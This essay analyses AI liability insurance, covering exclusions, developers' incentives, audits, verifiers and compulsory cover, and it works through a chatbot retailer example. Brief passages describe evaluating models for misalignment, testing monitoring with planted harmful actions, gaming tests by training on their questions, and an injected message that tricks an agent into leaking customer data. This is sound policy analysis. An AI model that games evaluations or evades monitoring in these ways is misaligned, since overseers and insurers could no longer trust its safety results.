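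The reason is that L was so low. When an insurer expects to pay out only a third of what it collects, even a modest discount is large compared with the losses that a safeguard can prevent. AIG's 25 percent discount around 2000 is an extreme case, because AIG was reportedly paying out just 11 percent of its premiums. The discount was worth more than twice as much as all the claims it could have prevented. (Insurers must also allow for rare disasters, so the true L was higher than in these quiet years and the true s lower.)

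So the discounts were large enough, but insurers tied them to the wrong things. AIG at least required an audit, but the California insurer gave its discount for a document, which may prevent hardly any attacks. A retailer that had authentication on most of its accounts could already answer yes on a typical form. Extending it to the last few accounts would earn no further discount, so s was zero for that step, even though those were the accounts a hacker would look for.

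For most of the safeguards that matter, s was therefore probably close to zero until about 2019, well below the 0.37 at which the retailer would install authentication. Since then, insurers have begun to require a few safeguards that they can name and partly check before they will issue a policy, while the rest still seem to earn little. Insurers could do better where they can measure security directly. For example, Google and Microsoft can tell an insurer whether a customer has switched on multi-factor authentication, so the customer's premium could depend on that setting instead of the customer's answer.

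AI insurers are starting from a worse position than cyber insurers did in one respect, because experts agree less about which safeguards prevent AI accidents than about passwords. Unless insurers test the systems they cover, s for early AI policies will probably be close to zero too, so a solvent company that lost such cover would lose little reward for being careful. The companies most likely to become careless after losing cover are those that adopted a safeguard only because an insurer insisted on it, and cyber insurers rarely insisted on much until they had suffered heavy losses from ransomware.

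## How do exclusions change the incentives of frontier AI developers?

The furniture retailer rents the model behind its chatbot from a frontier developer, one of the few companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that build the most capable general-purpose AI. If the model tends to leave out wall brackets, the retailer can check the chatbot's answers, but only the developer can retrain the model. Trout sees a growing consensus among scholars that developers can usually prevent AI losses more cheaply than users can. Exclusions in retailers' policies will make the models themselves safer only if some of the cost reaches the developers.

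### Who pays for an excluded loss?

Suppose the retailer pays the developer $3,000 a month. Developers' standard terms typically cap their liability to a business customer at about twelve months of fees, here $36,000. Developers also agree to cover some of their customers' legal costs, but these indemnities mainly concern intellectual property, such as a claim that the model copied somebody's text. After the bookcase accident, the retailer owes the visitor $1 million and can recover at most $36,000 from the developer.

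If the retailer has only $200,000, the visitor gets at most $236,000 and bears the rest of the loss. CSIS likewise describes liability caps pushing losses from developers to deployers and from deployers to consumers. If a faulty update caused accidents at 1,000 such retailers, the developer would owe its customers at most $36 million for $1 billion of harm, less than 4 percent.

Some contracts are more generous. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic has disclosed uncapped indemnities. But an uncapped indemnity for copyright claims would not compensate a visitor who broke a leg.

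The visitor never signed the retailer's contract, so the cap doesn't stop the visitor from suing the developer directly. While the retailer has $1 million of insurance, the visitor has little reason to do so, because the retailer is the easier target. An exclusion removes that money, which gives the visitor a reason to pursue a company with billions of dollars. Exclusions could therefore make developers pay for more accidents. Such cases would be hard to win, though, because the visitor would have to show that the model was defective and that the retailer's own instructions weren't to blame.

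### Will uninsured deployers ask for safer models?

While the retailer had insurance, an accident cost it only the $25,000 deductible, so it had little reason to care which model gave the safest advice. Without insurance, a model that halves its accident risk is worth $10,000 a year to the retailer, more than a quarter of what it pays the developer. If 1,000 retailers valued the safer model equally, a developer could charge them up to $10 million a year more in total. In principle, an exclusion therefore creates demand for safety that silent cover had suppressed.

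The retailer first has to know about the exclusion, and many firms apparently don't. It also has to know which model is safer. It can't learn this from its own accidents, which are too rare, or from tests of how well models write code. Trout lists this problem, where buyers know less than sellers about a product's risks, among the reasons markets can produce too little safety.

Small customers also have little bargaining power. A bank that spends $50 million a year on AI can ask for a higher cap or for the results of safety tests. The retailer has to accept the standard terms or go to another developer, whose terms are probably similar. There are few developers to choose from, since Anthropic alone receives 55 percent of what businesses spend on access to language models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). An insurer that covered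 1,000 retailers could compare models for all of them, as car insurers compare cars, but an insurer that excludes AI has no reason to.

CSIS argues that exclusions would slow AI adoption, because many businesses treat an activity they can't insure as if it were illegal. Developers would then lose sales until they made their models insurable. There is no sign of this yet. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's typical customer now spends about nine times as much as a year earlier. This is only weak evidence against CSIS's argument, because most policies probably had no AI exclusion during that year, and growth this fast would hide a modest effect.

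### What insurance do developers have?

Developers buy insurance partly because their customers insist on it. Trout calls general liability and cyber policies practically a prerequisite for selling to large businesses. A developer's general liability policy might pay if a physical product containing its AI injured somebody. Its errors and omissions policy might pay if an AI agent gave a customer false information or made an unauthorized trade. A few cyber policies might pay if the AI created a security hole. Insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most kinds of AI loss that have happened so far.

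Developers' insurance never provided much cover for a catastrophe. Trout considers it all but certain that their policies already exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. The policies also limit the payout on each claim. Even before insurers added AI exclusions, a developer would probably have had no cover for the damage if attackers used its model to black out a power grid. Adding an AI exclusion therefore mostly removes a developer's cover for ordinary accidents.

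Frontier developers' insurance cover is small for companies of their size. According to CSIS, OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to about $300 million. That is a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a copyright case. CSIS says that Anthropic is paying from its own funds and has reportedly considered using investors' money for future settlements. Sellers writes that Anthropic's insurance "didn’t fully pay" for the settlement, so insurers may have contributed something.

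In its October 2026 S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the US public, Anthropic said that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). It added that one insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

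These statements suggest that Anthropic isn't relying on insurers to pay for a disaster, and its doubt about insurers' expertise matches what insurers admit about themselves. But the statements aren't estimates, because companies list everything that might go wrong so that shareholders can't later say they weren't warned. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls such filings mostly boilerplate.

Sellers also mentions the rising cost of Anthropic's directors' and officers' insurance. An AI exclusion in this insurance could have the unusual effect of putting managers' own money at risk. Nearly every claim against the managers of an AI company involves AI, so a clause like W.R. Berkley's would leave them with almost no cover. The prospect of losing a house might trouble a manager far more than the company losing $300 million. But companies usually promise to pay their managers' legal costs, so the exclusion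 would matter mainly if the company went bankrupt or the law prevented it from paying.

### Why a captive adds no outside judgment

OpenAI has reportedly considered setting up a captive insurer, a subsidiary that insures its parent company. Suppose a developer puts $300 million into a captive and pays it a premium of $3 million a year. If the captive pays a $300 million claim, the developer's shareholders lose $300 million, as they would have without the captive, because they own it too. If the captive cuts the premium because the developer adopts a safeguard, the developer just pays less to its own subsidiary.

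The captive therefore leaves a solvent developer with the full incentive to invest in safety, as having no insurance would. It does not strengthen the incentive of a judgment-proof developer, because the captive can pay out only what the developer put in.

A captive insurer, which the developer owns, does not assess the developer's safety independently. Its underwriter works for the developer and would have trouble insisting on tests that delayed a profitable release. Yet the developer could show the captive's policy to a customer who asked for proof of insurance.

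Captives do have some value for safety. A developer can't easily spend the captive's money on computer chips, so the money is more likely to be available to victims. Some captives also buy reinsurance, and a reinsurer with its own money at risk may question the developer closely. Trout wants any insurance mandate for developers to rule out pure captives, which have no outsider with money at risk.

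### A $5 billion loss and a $2 trillion loss

As with the chemical manufacturers, whether an exclusion makes a developer more or less careful depends on how much the developer has to lose, how large the harm is, and how much of the risk its premium reflects. Developers' finances have changed so much that older answers are out of date. Using figures from mid-2025, when investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion, Trout thought a $20 billion liability could plausibly bankrupt it.

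Anthropic now has far more money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its funds at $131 billion before it went public. In November, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had received about $91.6 billion from selling shares to the public and another $26.0 billion from selling shares to seven technology companies. The total is roughly $249 billion, ignoring fees and spending since then. After the first day of trading, the company was worth about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

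Suppose a developer with these finances has a $300 million policy, the size of OpenAI's reported cover, with no deductible. One of its models could malfunction and disrupt thousands of businesses, doing $5 billion of damage, or help terrorists spread a disease that does $2 trillion of damage. Assume courts would hold the developer liable for all the damage, though in practice they might not. A safeguard would cut the yearly chance of either disaster by a tenth of a percentage point.

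| Yearly value of the safeguard | $5 billion loss | $2 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|
| To everybody | $5 million | $2 billion |
| To the developer, uninsured | $5 million | $249 million if it can lose only its cash, $1.75 billion if it can lose its market value |
| To the developer, $300 million policy, flat premium | $4.7 million | Same as uninsured |
| To the developer, $300 million policy, premium fully reflects risk | $5 million | $300,000 more than uninsured |

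The developer can easily pay $5 billion, so it already bears nearly all of this loss. If its premium was flat, an exclusion makes the safeguard about 6 percent more valuable to it. If the premium fully reflected the risk, an exclusion doesn't change the safeguard's value. For the retailer, losing flat-rate cover raised the value of checking the chatbot's answers by a factor of 40, from $250 to $10,000 a year.

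The $2 trillion loss is more than the developer can pay, and the share of the harm it would ignore depends on how much it stands to lose. If it cared only about losing the cash that victims can collect, it would ignore seven eighths of the harm. But its shareholders would also lose the future profits that make up most of its market value. Trout points out that the simple theory of judgment-proof firms omits this loss. With it included, the developer would ignore only about an eighth of the harm.

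Market value is an unstable measure of what a company has to lose. Anthropic's shares rose from about $82 to over $110 in the week before December 1, EconoTimes reports. The higher price valued the company at about $2 trillion, so by this measure it took only a week for Anthropic to nearly stop being judgment-proof for the larger disaster. Investors would also sell long before the damage reached $2 trillion. If a $200 billion disaster were enough to destroy the developer, it would have a strong reason to prevent disasters but little reason to stop a $200 billion one from becoming ten times worse.

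On either measure, losing the $300 million policy would barely make the developer less careful. Even at a price that fully reflects risk, the policy adds only $300,000 to an incentive of at least $249 million. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover, which would still add only $20 million. He doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave much differently if they had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. US property and casualty insurers together hold a surplus of around $1.1 trillion to pay unexpected losses, which wouldn't cover the larger disaster.

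The victims of that disaster would have to share Anthropic's $249 billion with its suppliers. Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If suppliers claimed all of that and a bankruptcy court divided the cash in proportion to what each creditor was owed, victims would receive about 9 cents per dollar of harm. They would probably get somewhat more, because suppliers could rent the computers to others, which would reduce their claims.

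Other developers are less financially secure. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with Anthropic's $17 billion, and its operating loss was 24 times Anthropic's. EconoTimes warns that the two companies' accounts aren't fully comparable. A $5 billion liability would equal half of OpenAI's revenue for that quarter. OpenAI was recently seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so it could presumably raise the money unless the accident had frightened investors away.

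Insurance could matter more for small developers. The safeguard against the $5 billion disaster would be worth $1 million a year to an uninsured developer with $1 billion to lose, and $1.3 million if that developer had $300 million of cover and its premium fully reflected its risk. An exclusion would therefore remove almost a quarter of its incentive. But no insurer seems to set developers' premiums that precisely today, so current exclusions probably affect deployers much more than the developers who could fix the models.

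### Would a rich developer still be too careless?

A developer that can pay for a disaster may still do too little to prevent it. Trout finds judgment-proofness, the inability to pay the damages one owes, less important for the big developers than several other problems, and he expects insurers to be able to correct most of those other problems.

Competition can lead a developer to skip many worthwhile safety tests, even if it would pay for all the damage from a disaster itself. Anthropic's revenue is now almost $6 billion a month. Suppose that delaying a new model by a month for more tests would cost it a tenth of that, about $570 million, because customers would switch to a competitor. If the tests guard against the $5 billion disaster, the delay is worth it to the developer only if it cuts the chance of that disaster by more than 11 percentage points. But the customers who switch still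 get a good model, so society might lose only a tenth as much, say $57 million. The delay would then be worth it to society if it cut the chance by just over 1 percentage point.

A fair premium wouldn't stop developers from skipping the tests to keep up with competitors. It charges a developer for the harm it can expect to cause, and a solvent developer already bears that cost. To offset the competitive pressure, an insurer would have to cut the premium of a developer that ran the tests by about ten times what the tests save the insurer. Refusing to cover any developer that hadn't run the tests could work better, because no developer would then lose customers to a competitor that skipped them. But this would work only if developers needed the insurance, which they currently don't.

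Developers sometimes slow down without an insurer demanding it. In its S-1, Anthropic says that it may delay, restrict or cancel a model that needs more testing, and warns investors that this could hurt its competitive position. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* that by late November the company had delayed training its next model and was asking for mandatory checks on AI. But Mowshowitz interprets the S-1 to mean that Anthropic won't slow down alone for long. He notes that its core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to rivals if the plan fails. One delay by a company with the largest share of the business market doesn't show that a company in third place would do the same.

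**Research that helps rivals.** Suppose a new safety method costs $100 million and would cut each of four developers' chances of a $5 billion disaster by 1 percentage point. The method is worth $50 million to each developer and $200 million to all four together, but none will pay for it alone if the other three can copy it for free. An insurer that covered all four might pay for such research, as malpractice insurers helped to do for anesthesia, but it would save only $12 million here if each policy were limited to $300 million. Losing that insurer would therefore hardly reduce safety research. A developer may also fund the research because a model that follows instructions more reliably is a better product.

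**Shared reputation.** Trout worries about an AI version of Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at a Pennsylvania nuclear plant that damaged the whole industry's reputation. If an accident at OpenAI cut the value of both OpenAI and Anthropic by a fifth, OpenAI's investors would lose $250 billion, based on its valuation target, and Anthropic's would lose $350 billion. OpenAI has no financial reason to care about Anthropic's loss, so it would be less careful than would be best for the industry as a whole.

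If OpenAI's value fell by a fifth after an accident, its investors would lose $250 billion, 50 times the $5 billion liability. The one-fifth fall is hypothetical, but even a 1 percent fall would cost them $12.5 billion. For a big developer, reputation is probably a stronger reason for care than liability, and a far stronger one than anything a $300 million policy could provide. Reputation encourages care only if people can trace the accident to the developer. They usually can when a product is faulty, but investigators may never learn which AI model helped a terrorist.

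A developer that expects the government to rescue it has less to fear from a disaster. Anthropic is now large enough for a rescue to be plausible. It has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to its suppliers, and its shareholders include Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, so its collapse would cause damage well beyond its own investors. But a rescue might not help those investors much. If the government paid the victims and took the company's shares in return, the owners would lose as much as in a bankruptcy.

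Developers also can't count on the government's goodwill. CSIS notes that in 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models, and that a group of state attorneys general opened an investigation into OpenAI. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, has demanded information from Anthropic, according to Sellers. An order to withdraw a model immediately costs a developer revenue, whereas the premium on a $300 million policy is a minor expense. Regulation can therefore make developers more careful even when insurance can't, but officials also have to know which practices are safe.

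Competition worsens the overconfidence that Trout expects in young companies. If five developers each estimate how dangerous a new kind of model is, the one with the lowest estimate will release it first, even if the other four were right to wait. Trout calls this the unilateralist's curse.

Developers seem to have thought about disasters. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But a company can know that a risk exists and still misjudge its size, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic considerably plays down the danger in the same filing.

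Employees might also restrain their company. They know more about its models than outsiders do, and California's ban on non-compete agreements lets them move to a rival. When OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, more than 700 employees threatened to leave, and he soon returned. They used their considerable power to bring back an executive rather than to demand a safeguard. In July 2026, over 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support tools for slowing automated AI development. They may have turned to the government because they doubted that any company would slow down by itself. Many employees also own shares in their companies, which gives them a reason to want fast growth.

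Concern for its reputation and pressure from regulators and employees make it unlikely that a large developer would become reckless because it lost a $300 million policy. These pressures don't make up for everything on Trout's list, since they may not prevent a disaster that nobody foresees. An insurer could help if it spotted such a danger before the developer did.

### Can an outsider tell how careful a developer is?

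Suppose an insurer hires independent evaluators to judge whether a developer's models could cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals the developer didn't intend, which is called misalignment. The developer shows the evaluators internal material that it leaves out of its public safety reports, so they know more than an ordinary insurer would.

The evaluators might conclude that the risk is low, but mainly because the models have limited abilities, rather than because of the developer's safeguards or training. An insurer that priced by risk would then charge this developer the same low premium as a careless developer whose models had the same limits, so neither would save money by being careful. As models become more capable, the insurer would have to raise both premiums, perhaps before it had learned which developer was doing better safety work.

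The evaluators might also doubt that their tests would detect a higher risk. An insurance inspector can count the walls of a fuel tank, and everyone agrees that two are safer than one, but nobody has an equally reliable way to check whether training has given a model the right goals.

Some precautions are easier to observe. The evaluators could learn from internal records that the developer monitors its models less closely than its public reports suggest. An insurer that had read only those reports would give the developer too large a discount. An insurer could also plant harmful actions among a model's ordinary work and count how many the developer's monitoring catches, or hire experts to try to get dangerous weapons advice out of the model. It could then base premiums on the results. So s could be well above zero for monitoring and safeguards against misuse, but would stay close to zero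 for alignment training.

Getting that access would be difficult at today's policy limits. If better monitoring cut the yearly chance of a full claim on a $300 million policy by a tenth of a percentage point, the insurer would save an average of $300,000 a year, enough to employ one or two experts. Several insurers could share the cost of one review, but the evaluators would still depend on the developer's cooperation. A developer with $249 billion can turn away an insurer whose questions it dislikes, because it can pay a $300 million claim itself.

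## What would restore the reward for safety, and what could go wrong?

A developer with $249 billion can do without insurers, but the furniture retailer may want its insurance back. For that insurance to reward safety, the insurer has to observe the retailer's precautions and charge less when they are good. The coverage limit also has to be high enough to matter, and the retailer needs a reason to buy. Most proposals meet only one or two of these conditions, and some require far more government action than others.

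### Exclusions that lift after an audit

An insurer could attach CG 40 47 to most policies but leave it off for any retailer whose chatbot passes an independent audit. This needs no new law, although CSIS suggests that a state insurance commissioner could encourage insurers to restore cover or cut premiums for systems that meet a recognized standard. The audit would let the insurer see what precautions a retailer has taken, and restoring cover would reward the retailer for taking them.

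Trout and colleagues compare four standards that auditors might use. ISO 42001 (from the International Organization for Standardization, not the Insurance Services Office) doesn't mention made-up answers. The US government's voluntary framework recommends measuring them but offers no certification, and STAR for AI covers them only under a general check on outputs. AIUC-1 is much more specific, prescribing safeguards such as filters that compare an answer with its sources and requiring systems to reach set scores in quarterly tests run by outside evaluators.

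AIUC writes this standard and sells insurance only to firms that meet it, such as the voice-generation company ElevenLabs. AIUC has a reason to keep the standard strict, because its business depends on low claims, but it also gains a customer whenever a firm passes.

Suppose the retailer's insurer restores the $1 million of cover at no extra charge if the retailer passes an audit. With staff checking the chatbot's answers, the cover saves the retailer $9,750 a year in expected damages, so the audit is worthwhile if it costs less than that. But once the retailer has its certificate, it could stop the checks. It would save $4,000 in wages and expect to pay only $250 more in deductibles, whereas an uninsured retailer that stopped checking would expect to be $6,000 worse off overall. A conditional exclusion can therefore leave a firm less careful than a blanket one would, unless auditors return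 often enough to notice that the checks have stopped.

Under the quarterly tests that Trout and colleagues propose, evaluators would soon notice if the chatbot got worse. But auditors would review the company's practices only once a year, so they might not notice for most of a year that nobody was checking the chatbot's answers.

### Do test scores predict losses?

Insurers could also base premiums on test results, so that a retailer gains by doing better than the minimum. Trout and colleagues propose a formula in which the insurer multiplies the cost of an incident by its probability and by how much the customer uses the system, then adjusts for the system's design, the industry and the risk of many claims at once. Insurers would estimate the probability from ordinary performance tests and use red teaming to find out how bad an incident could get.

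Suppose the chatbot answers 10,000 questions a year about tall furniture and forgets the wall bracket in 2 percent of its test answers. The insurer can expect 200 bad answers a year. If one bad answer in 10,000 leads to a $1 million injury, the fair premium is $20,000. The 2 percent comes from testing, but nobody has measured how often a bad answer leads to an injury. An insurer that assumed one in 30,000 would charge about $6,700, and a retailer that halved its bad answers would save about $3,300 instead of $10,000, which is too little to pay for the $4,000 checks.

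At least that insurer would still charge safer retailers less. It is worse if a high score doesn't mean that a system is safe. A supplier could train the chatbot on the test's questions about bookcases, and the chatbot would then pass while giving bad advice about wardrobes. Trout and colleagues warn that a standard written into law could be "uncorrelated with risk, compliance theater, or easily gamed". New, secret questions every quarter would make cheating harder, but their writers can only include dangers they have thought of.

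The best evidence would be a comparison of firms' test scores with their later claims, but nobody seems to have published one for AI. Trout and colleagues point instead to cyber insurance, where the best-performing quarter of large insurers pay out a much smaller share of their premiums than average. They attribute part of this gap to screening and monitoring. But a gap would appear even if every insurer were equally skilled, because ranking insurers by their results puts lucky ones at the top.

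In a German survey, insured businesses' cyber losses rose by about 70 percent over four years, compared with 250 percent for the whole economy. However, insurers may have accepted companies that were already improving their security.

Scores can work where the danger changes slowly. The Insurance Services Office grades towns on their fire services, and property insurers charge less where the grades are better. Property insurers have had decades of fires to check those grades against, but AI insurers won't have that long to check the scores for any one model.

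Continuous monitoring could replace occasional tests. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a start-up that wants to watch every AI agent a company runs, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk. The retailer couldn't switch off this safeguard between audits without Harbor noticing. But software can probably recognize an unauthorized refund more easily than a missing sentence about a wall bracket. Harbor has raised only $10 million, enough for ten claims of the retailer's size unless a bigger insurer backs it.

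### Telling firms what they have lost

CSIS wants the association of state insurance regulators to set a deadline for insurers to declare, for each kind of policy, whether they cover AI losses, exclude them or leave the matter open. Trout and colleagues recommend the same step, which Lloyd's of London took for cyber risk. CSIS also asks regulators to combine the filings they already hold into a national map of gaps in coverage.

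Such declarations mainly give firms a reason to buy insurance. They could also improve safety even if no one bought a policy, by alerting solvent firms that their own money is at stake. CSIS accepts that the deadline would prompt some insurers to add exclusions. For the retailer, learning of an exclusion then may be better than discovering it after the accident. For the smaller chemical manufacturer, it would change little.

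### Incident databases

Insurers also need data to set prices. CSIS proposes a federal database of AI incidents with a voluntary part and a compulsory part. The voluntary part would copy a system that NASA has run for the aviation regulator since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send in tens of thousands of near-miss reports a year. NASA removes their names, and they receive some protection from punishment. The compulsory part would cover serious AI incidents in health care and critical infrastructure, and it probably needs an act of Congress.

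CSIS expects actuaries to use these reports to calculate how often AI fails. Voluntary reports alone won't be enough, because forty reports of bad furniture advice could come from a million conversations or a billion, and no one would know how many retailers hadn't reported failures. Compulsory reporting would be more useful for pricing, provided it also collected figures on use and cost.

The database would have to keep some reports confidential for longer, such as one about a message that tricks an AI agent into sending out customers' data, because attackers could reuse the message. CSIS also argues that reports of AI failures, unlike reports of software vulnerabilities, give attackers nothing to use, but that is true only of some reports, such as the one about the bookcase advice.

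Compulsory reporting has broad support. Schwarcz and Wolff, who doubt that insurers can regulate AI, want it too, and Trout and colleagues want it for severe incidents. But even a good database shows only how dangerous chatbots are in general, so the insurer still has to find out whether a particular retailer's staff check the chatbot's answers.

### Licensed verifiers

Governments could help with that by licensing expert bodies to verify AI systems. The nonprofit Fathom developed the idea of these "independent verification organizations" and paid for the CSIS paper that recommends them. CSIS describes these measures:

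| Place | Measure | Stage in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | Licenses up to five verifiers in a voluntary pilot from July 2027. A verification counts as evidence in court. | Law since June |
| Illinois | Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and have outside audits | Law since July |
| New York | Frontier developers must have outside audits | Law |
| Ohio | Verification creates a presumption that the firm isn't liable | Bill, in committee in August |
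| California | Certification protects a firm from some liability | Bill |
| US Congress | Large frontier developers must hire a licensed verifier and repeat the review every six months | Discussion draft, June |

As CSIS describes them, none of these measures requires anyone to buy insurance or creates a public fund for AI losses. The federal draft would also block state laws on AI model development for three years, possibly including the rules in Illinois and New York.

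A verifier can observe a firm's safety effort, but the reward for passing can undo the benefit. Under Ohio's bill, an injured person could overcome the presumption in a verified firm's favor only with clear and convincing evidence that the firm had misbehaved on purpose, misled the verifier or hidden serious risks. Once verified, the retailer would have little reason to do more than the standard requires, as if it had full insurance at a flat price. It would also hardly need insurance, and the visitor with the broken leg would probably get nothing. Trout and colleagues object to granting blanket immunity in exchange for certification. Such immunity would also shrink the market for AIUC's policies. Connecticut's law is safer because it lets the verification count as evidence and leaves the decision to the court.

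Gabriel Weil, lead author of *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, objects that developers who choose and pay their verifiers can shop around for a lenient one, as sellers of mortgage securities did with credit rating agencies before 2008. CSIS replies that the state would license the verifiers, and that Connecticut and Ohio ban verifiers' staff from working for or owning shares in the companies they check. These bans don't remove the main temptation to be lenient, because a verifier that rejects too many customers still loses their fees. The conflict of interest would be smaller if an insurer chose the verifier, since a lenient report could cost the insurer money.

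### Two kinds of compulsory insurance

Even with better information, the smaller chemical manufacturer won't buy insurance that mostly benefits its neighbors unless it is required to. Trout contrasts two ways to design such a requirement.

The first is broad and shallow. Many developers and deployers must insure against many kinds of AI harm, with coverage limits of about $100 million, and the law lets them use captives and accept exclusions. Trout expects several insurers to compete for this business, each doing little research and waiting to see what claims arrive. The insurers would exclude catastrophes, and the biggest AI companies would insure themselves through captives. He predicts little or no benefit to society.

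That seems right for frontier developers but too pessimistic for some deployers. A $100 million policy without exclusions would cover all the damage from the smaller manufacturer's explosion. If the premium reflected enough of the risk, the firm would hire the engineers. But if insurers charged every retailer the same premium, a law requiring such cover would remove nearly all of the retailer's financial reason to check its chatbot. Requiring cover without exclusions therefore makes sense only for firms that can't pay for the harm they might do, and only in industries where insurers can observe precautions.

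Trout prefers a mandate that would require only the few developers at the frontier to insure, and only against named catastrophes, such as attacks with biological weapons or the failure of a power grid. Each would need at least $2 billion of cover, without the usual exclusions, from an insurer that has a high financial rating and isn't a pure captive.

Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover at 6 to 10 percent of the limit per year. He expects nobody to sell cover far above $500 million. A law requiring more cover than insurers will sell could stop every developer from operating, much as hazardous waste sites closed in 1985 when they couldn't meet an insurance requirement. Trout wants the government to prevent this by encouraging developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If they refused, the government would threaten to make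 insurance companies pool their money in a joint underwriting association and provide the cover.

At the same rates, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, which Anthropic could easily afford. But a premium that fully reflected the risk would add only $2 million a year to the developer's incentive to adopt the earlier safeguard against the $2 trillion disaster. If insurers charged more because the risk was uncertain, the incentive could be larger, since even a 10 percent discount for the safeguard would save $20 million on a $200 million premium.

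The mandate's greater power comes from refusal. A developer that must have insurance to operate can't turn away an insurer whose questions it dislikes.

### Would developers police one another?

Suppose four developers own a mutual equally and one of them causes a $2 billion claim. Each loses $500 million, so the developer at fault pays only a quarter of the claim. But the other three stand to lose $1.5 billion between them, which gives them good reason to inspect that developer. They also know more about AI than any insurance company does. Trout suggests that they lend engineers to the mutual.

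Nuclear power is an encouraging example. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), written before Trout joined AIUC, describes how members of the nuclear operators' mutual insurer must also join an institute that inspects plants and shares good practice. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute passed them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

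A mutual insurer might be harder for AI developers to run than for nuclear utilities. The utilities mostly served separate areas, while AI developers compete for the same customers and would have to show unreleased models to rivals. With so few members, the mutual might also be unwilling to expel its largest one, because that member would pay a big share of the premiums.

### Can anybody price an unprecedented disaster?

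Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers can tell how risky a particular AI company is. Trout admits this is a serious difficulty but notes that government agencies would face it too. His review of past disasters suggests that insurers cope fairly well with dangers they have thought about. Life insurers had modeled pandemics and came through COVID-19 without great trouble, but business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily.

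Experts have already named many possible AI disasters, so insurers could at least consider them. The Treasury already gives insurers an imagined terrorist attack to model every year, and Trout and colleagues suggest using one that involves AI. But insurers may still have no reliable estimate of how likely a named disaster is. The fair annual premium for a $2 billion claim is $200,000 if the chance each year is 1 in 10,000, but $20 million if it is 1 in 100.

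An insurer can survive that uncertainty by charging $120 million. Rewarding safety is harder, because the insurer has to know which developer's precautions work. Trout acknowledges that cyber insurers' overall profits are weak evidence of whether they priced individual customers correctly. As a fallback, he proposes requiring specific practices and charging by the scale of a developer's business, but neither would reward precautions that nobody can check.

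### Lobbying and regulation

Insurers that have to pay for AI disasters might lobby for weaker liability laws instead of pushing for safer models. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people lobby on the other side, and that a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found that insurers had surprisingly little influence. He adds that courts tend to award more when a defendant is insured, though if anything this gives insurers another reason to lobby.

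The danger is greater if one insurer covers the whole industry under negligence law. Courts often judge a company's care by comparing it with normal industry practice, so the insurer can limit the claims it pays by keeping that practice lax. Strict liability prevents this because a developer would have to pay for the harm it caused however careless its competitors were.

Legislators might also treat compulsory insurance as a substitute for direct regulation. Trout takes this risk seriously but says the two can support each other. For instance, insurers helped develop the airbag and then lobbied the government to require it. The nuclear institute's warnings had more force because it could send them to a regulator. A mutual of AI developers would have less power if no regulator could act on what it found.

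### Charging for disasters that didn't happen

A $2 billion policy covers only a thousandth of a $2 trillion disaster. Weil and colleagues would address harm on this scale partly by changing liability law. They recommend strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance for some uses, and larger punitive damages for catastrophic risks that nobody can insure. Two of the authors work for a research company linked to the Japanese insurer Aioi Nissay Dowa, and one works for the insurer itself, which could gain from new demand for cover.

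Legislatures would probably have to act. American courts already impose strict liability for unusually dangerous activities such as blasting, but Weil and colleagues think most courts wouldn't extend it to AI agents unless a major event forced them to.

The punitive damages are meant to charge a developer for a catastrophe it risked but didn't cause. Suppose a model malfunctions and does $50 million of damage, and the evidence shows it had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing the $2 trillion disaster instead. The developer could have paid at most $249 billion for that disaster, leaving about $1.75 trillion unpaid. A court could add a thousandth of the unpaid amount, $1.75 billion, to the damages for the actual accident, so that the developer pays for the risk while it still has the money.

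Of the proposals here, only this one gives a developer a reason to prevent damage beyond the value of everything it owns. But the court has to estimate the risk. If the chance was really 1 in 100,000, the right addition is $17.5 million, and experts could easily disagree by that much.

The proposal also conflicts with incident databases. Developers would have a strong reason to hide near misses if each one could cost them billions. The aviation system works because it protects people who report. Legislators could protect reports of incidents that hurt nobody and reserve punitive damages for accidents with victims. Even then, victims' lawyers would want to see the protected reports, because a series of near misses would help prove how large the risk was.

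### The nuclear precedent

Trout would copy more of the nuclear system, including a limit on liability. Electric utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The act requires operators to carry insurance and directs claims to them, so victims don't have to work out which supplier was to blame.

The money comes in layers. According to Trout and colleagues, private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, operators jointly contribute roughly the next $13 billion after the accident, and the government provides a backstop. Each operator therefore has a financial stake in the others' safety as well as its own. CSIS reports that Trout and colleagues have sketched an AI version with a similar private layer and an industry pool in the low tens of billions.

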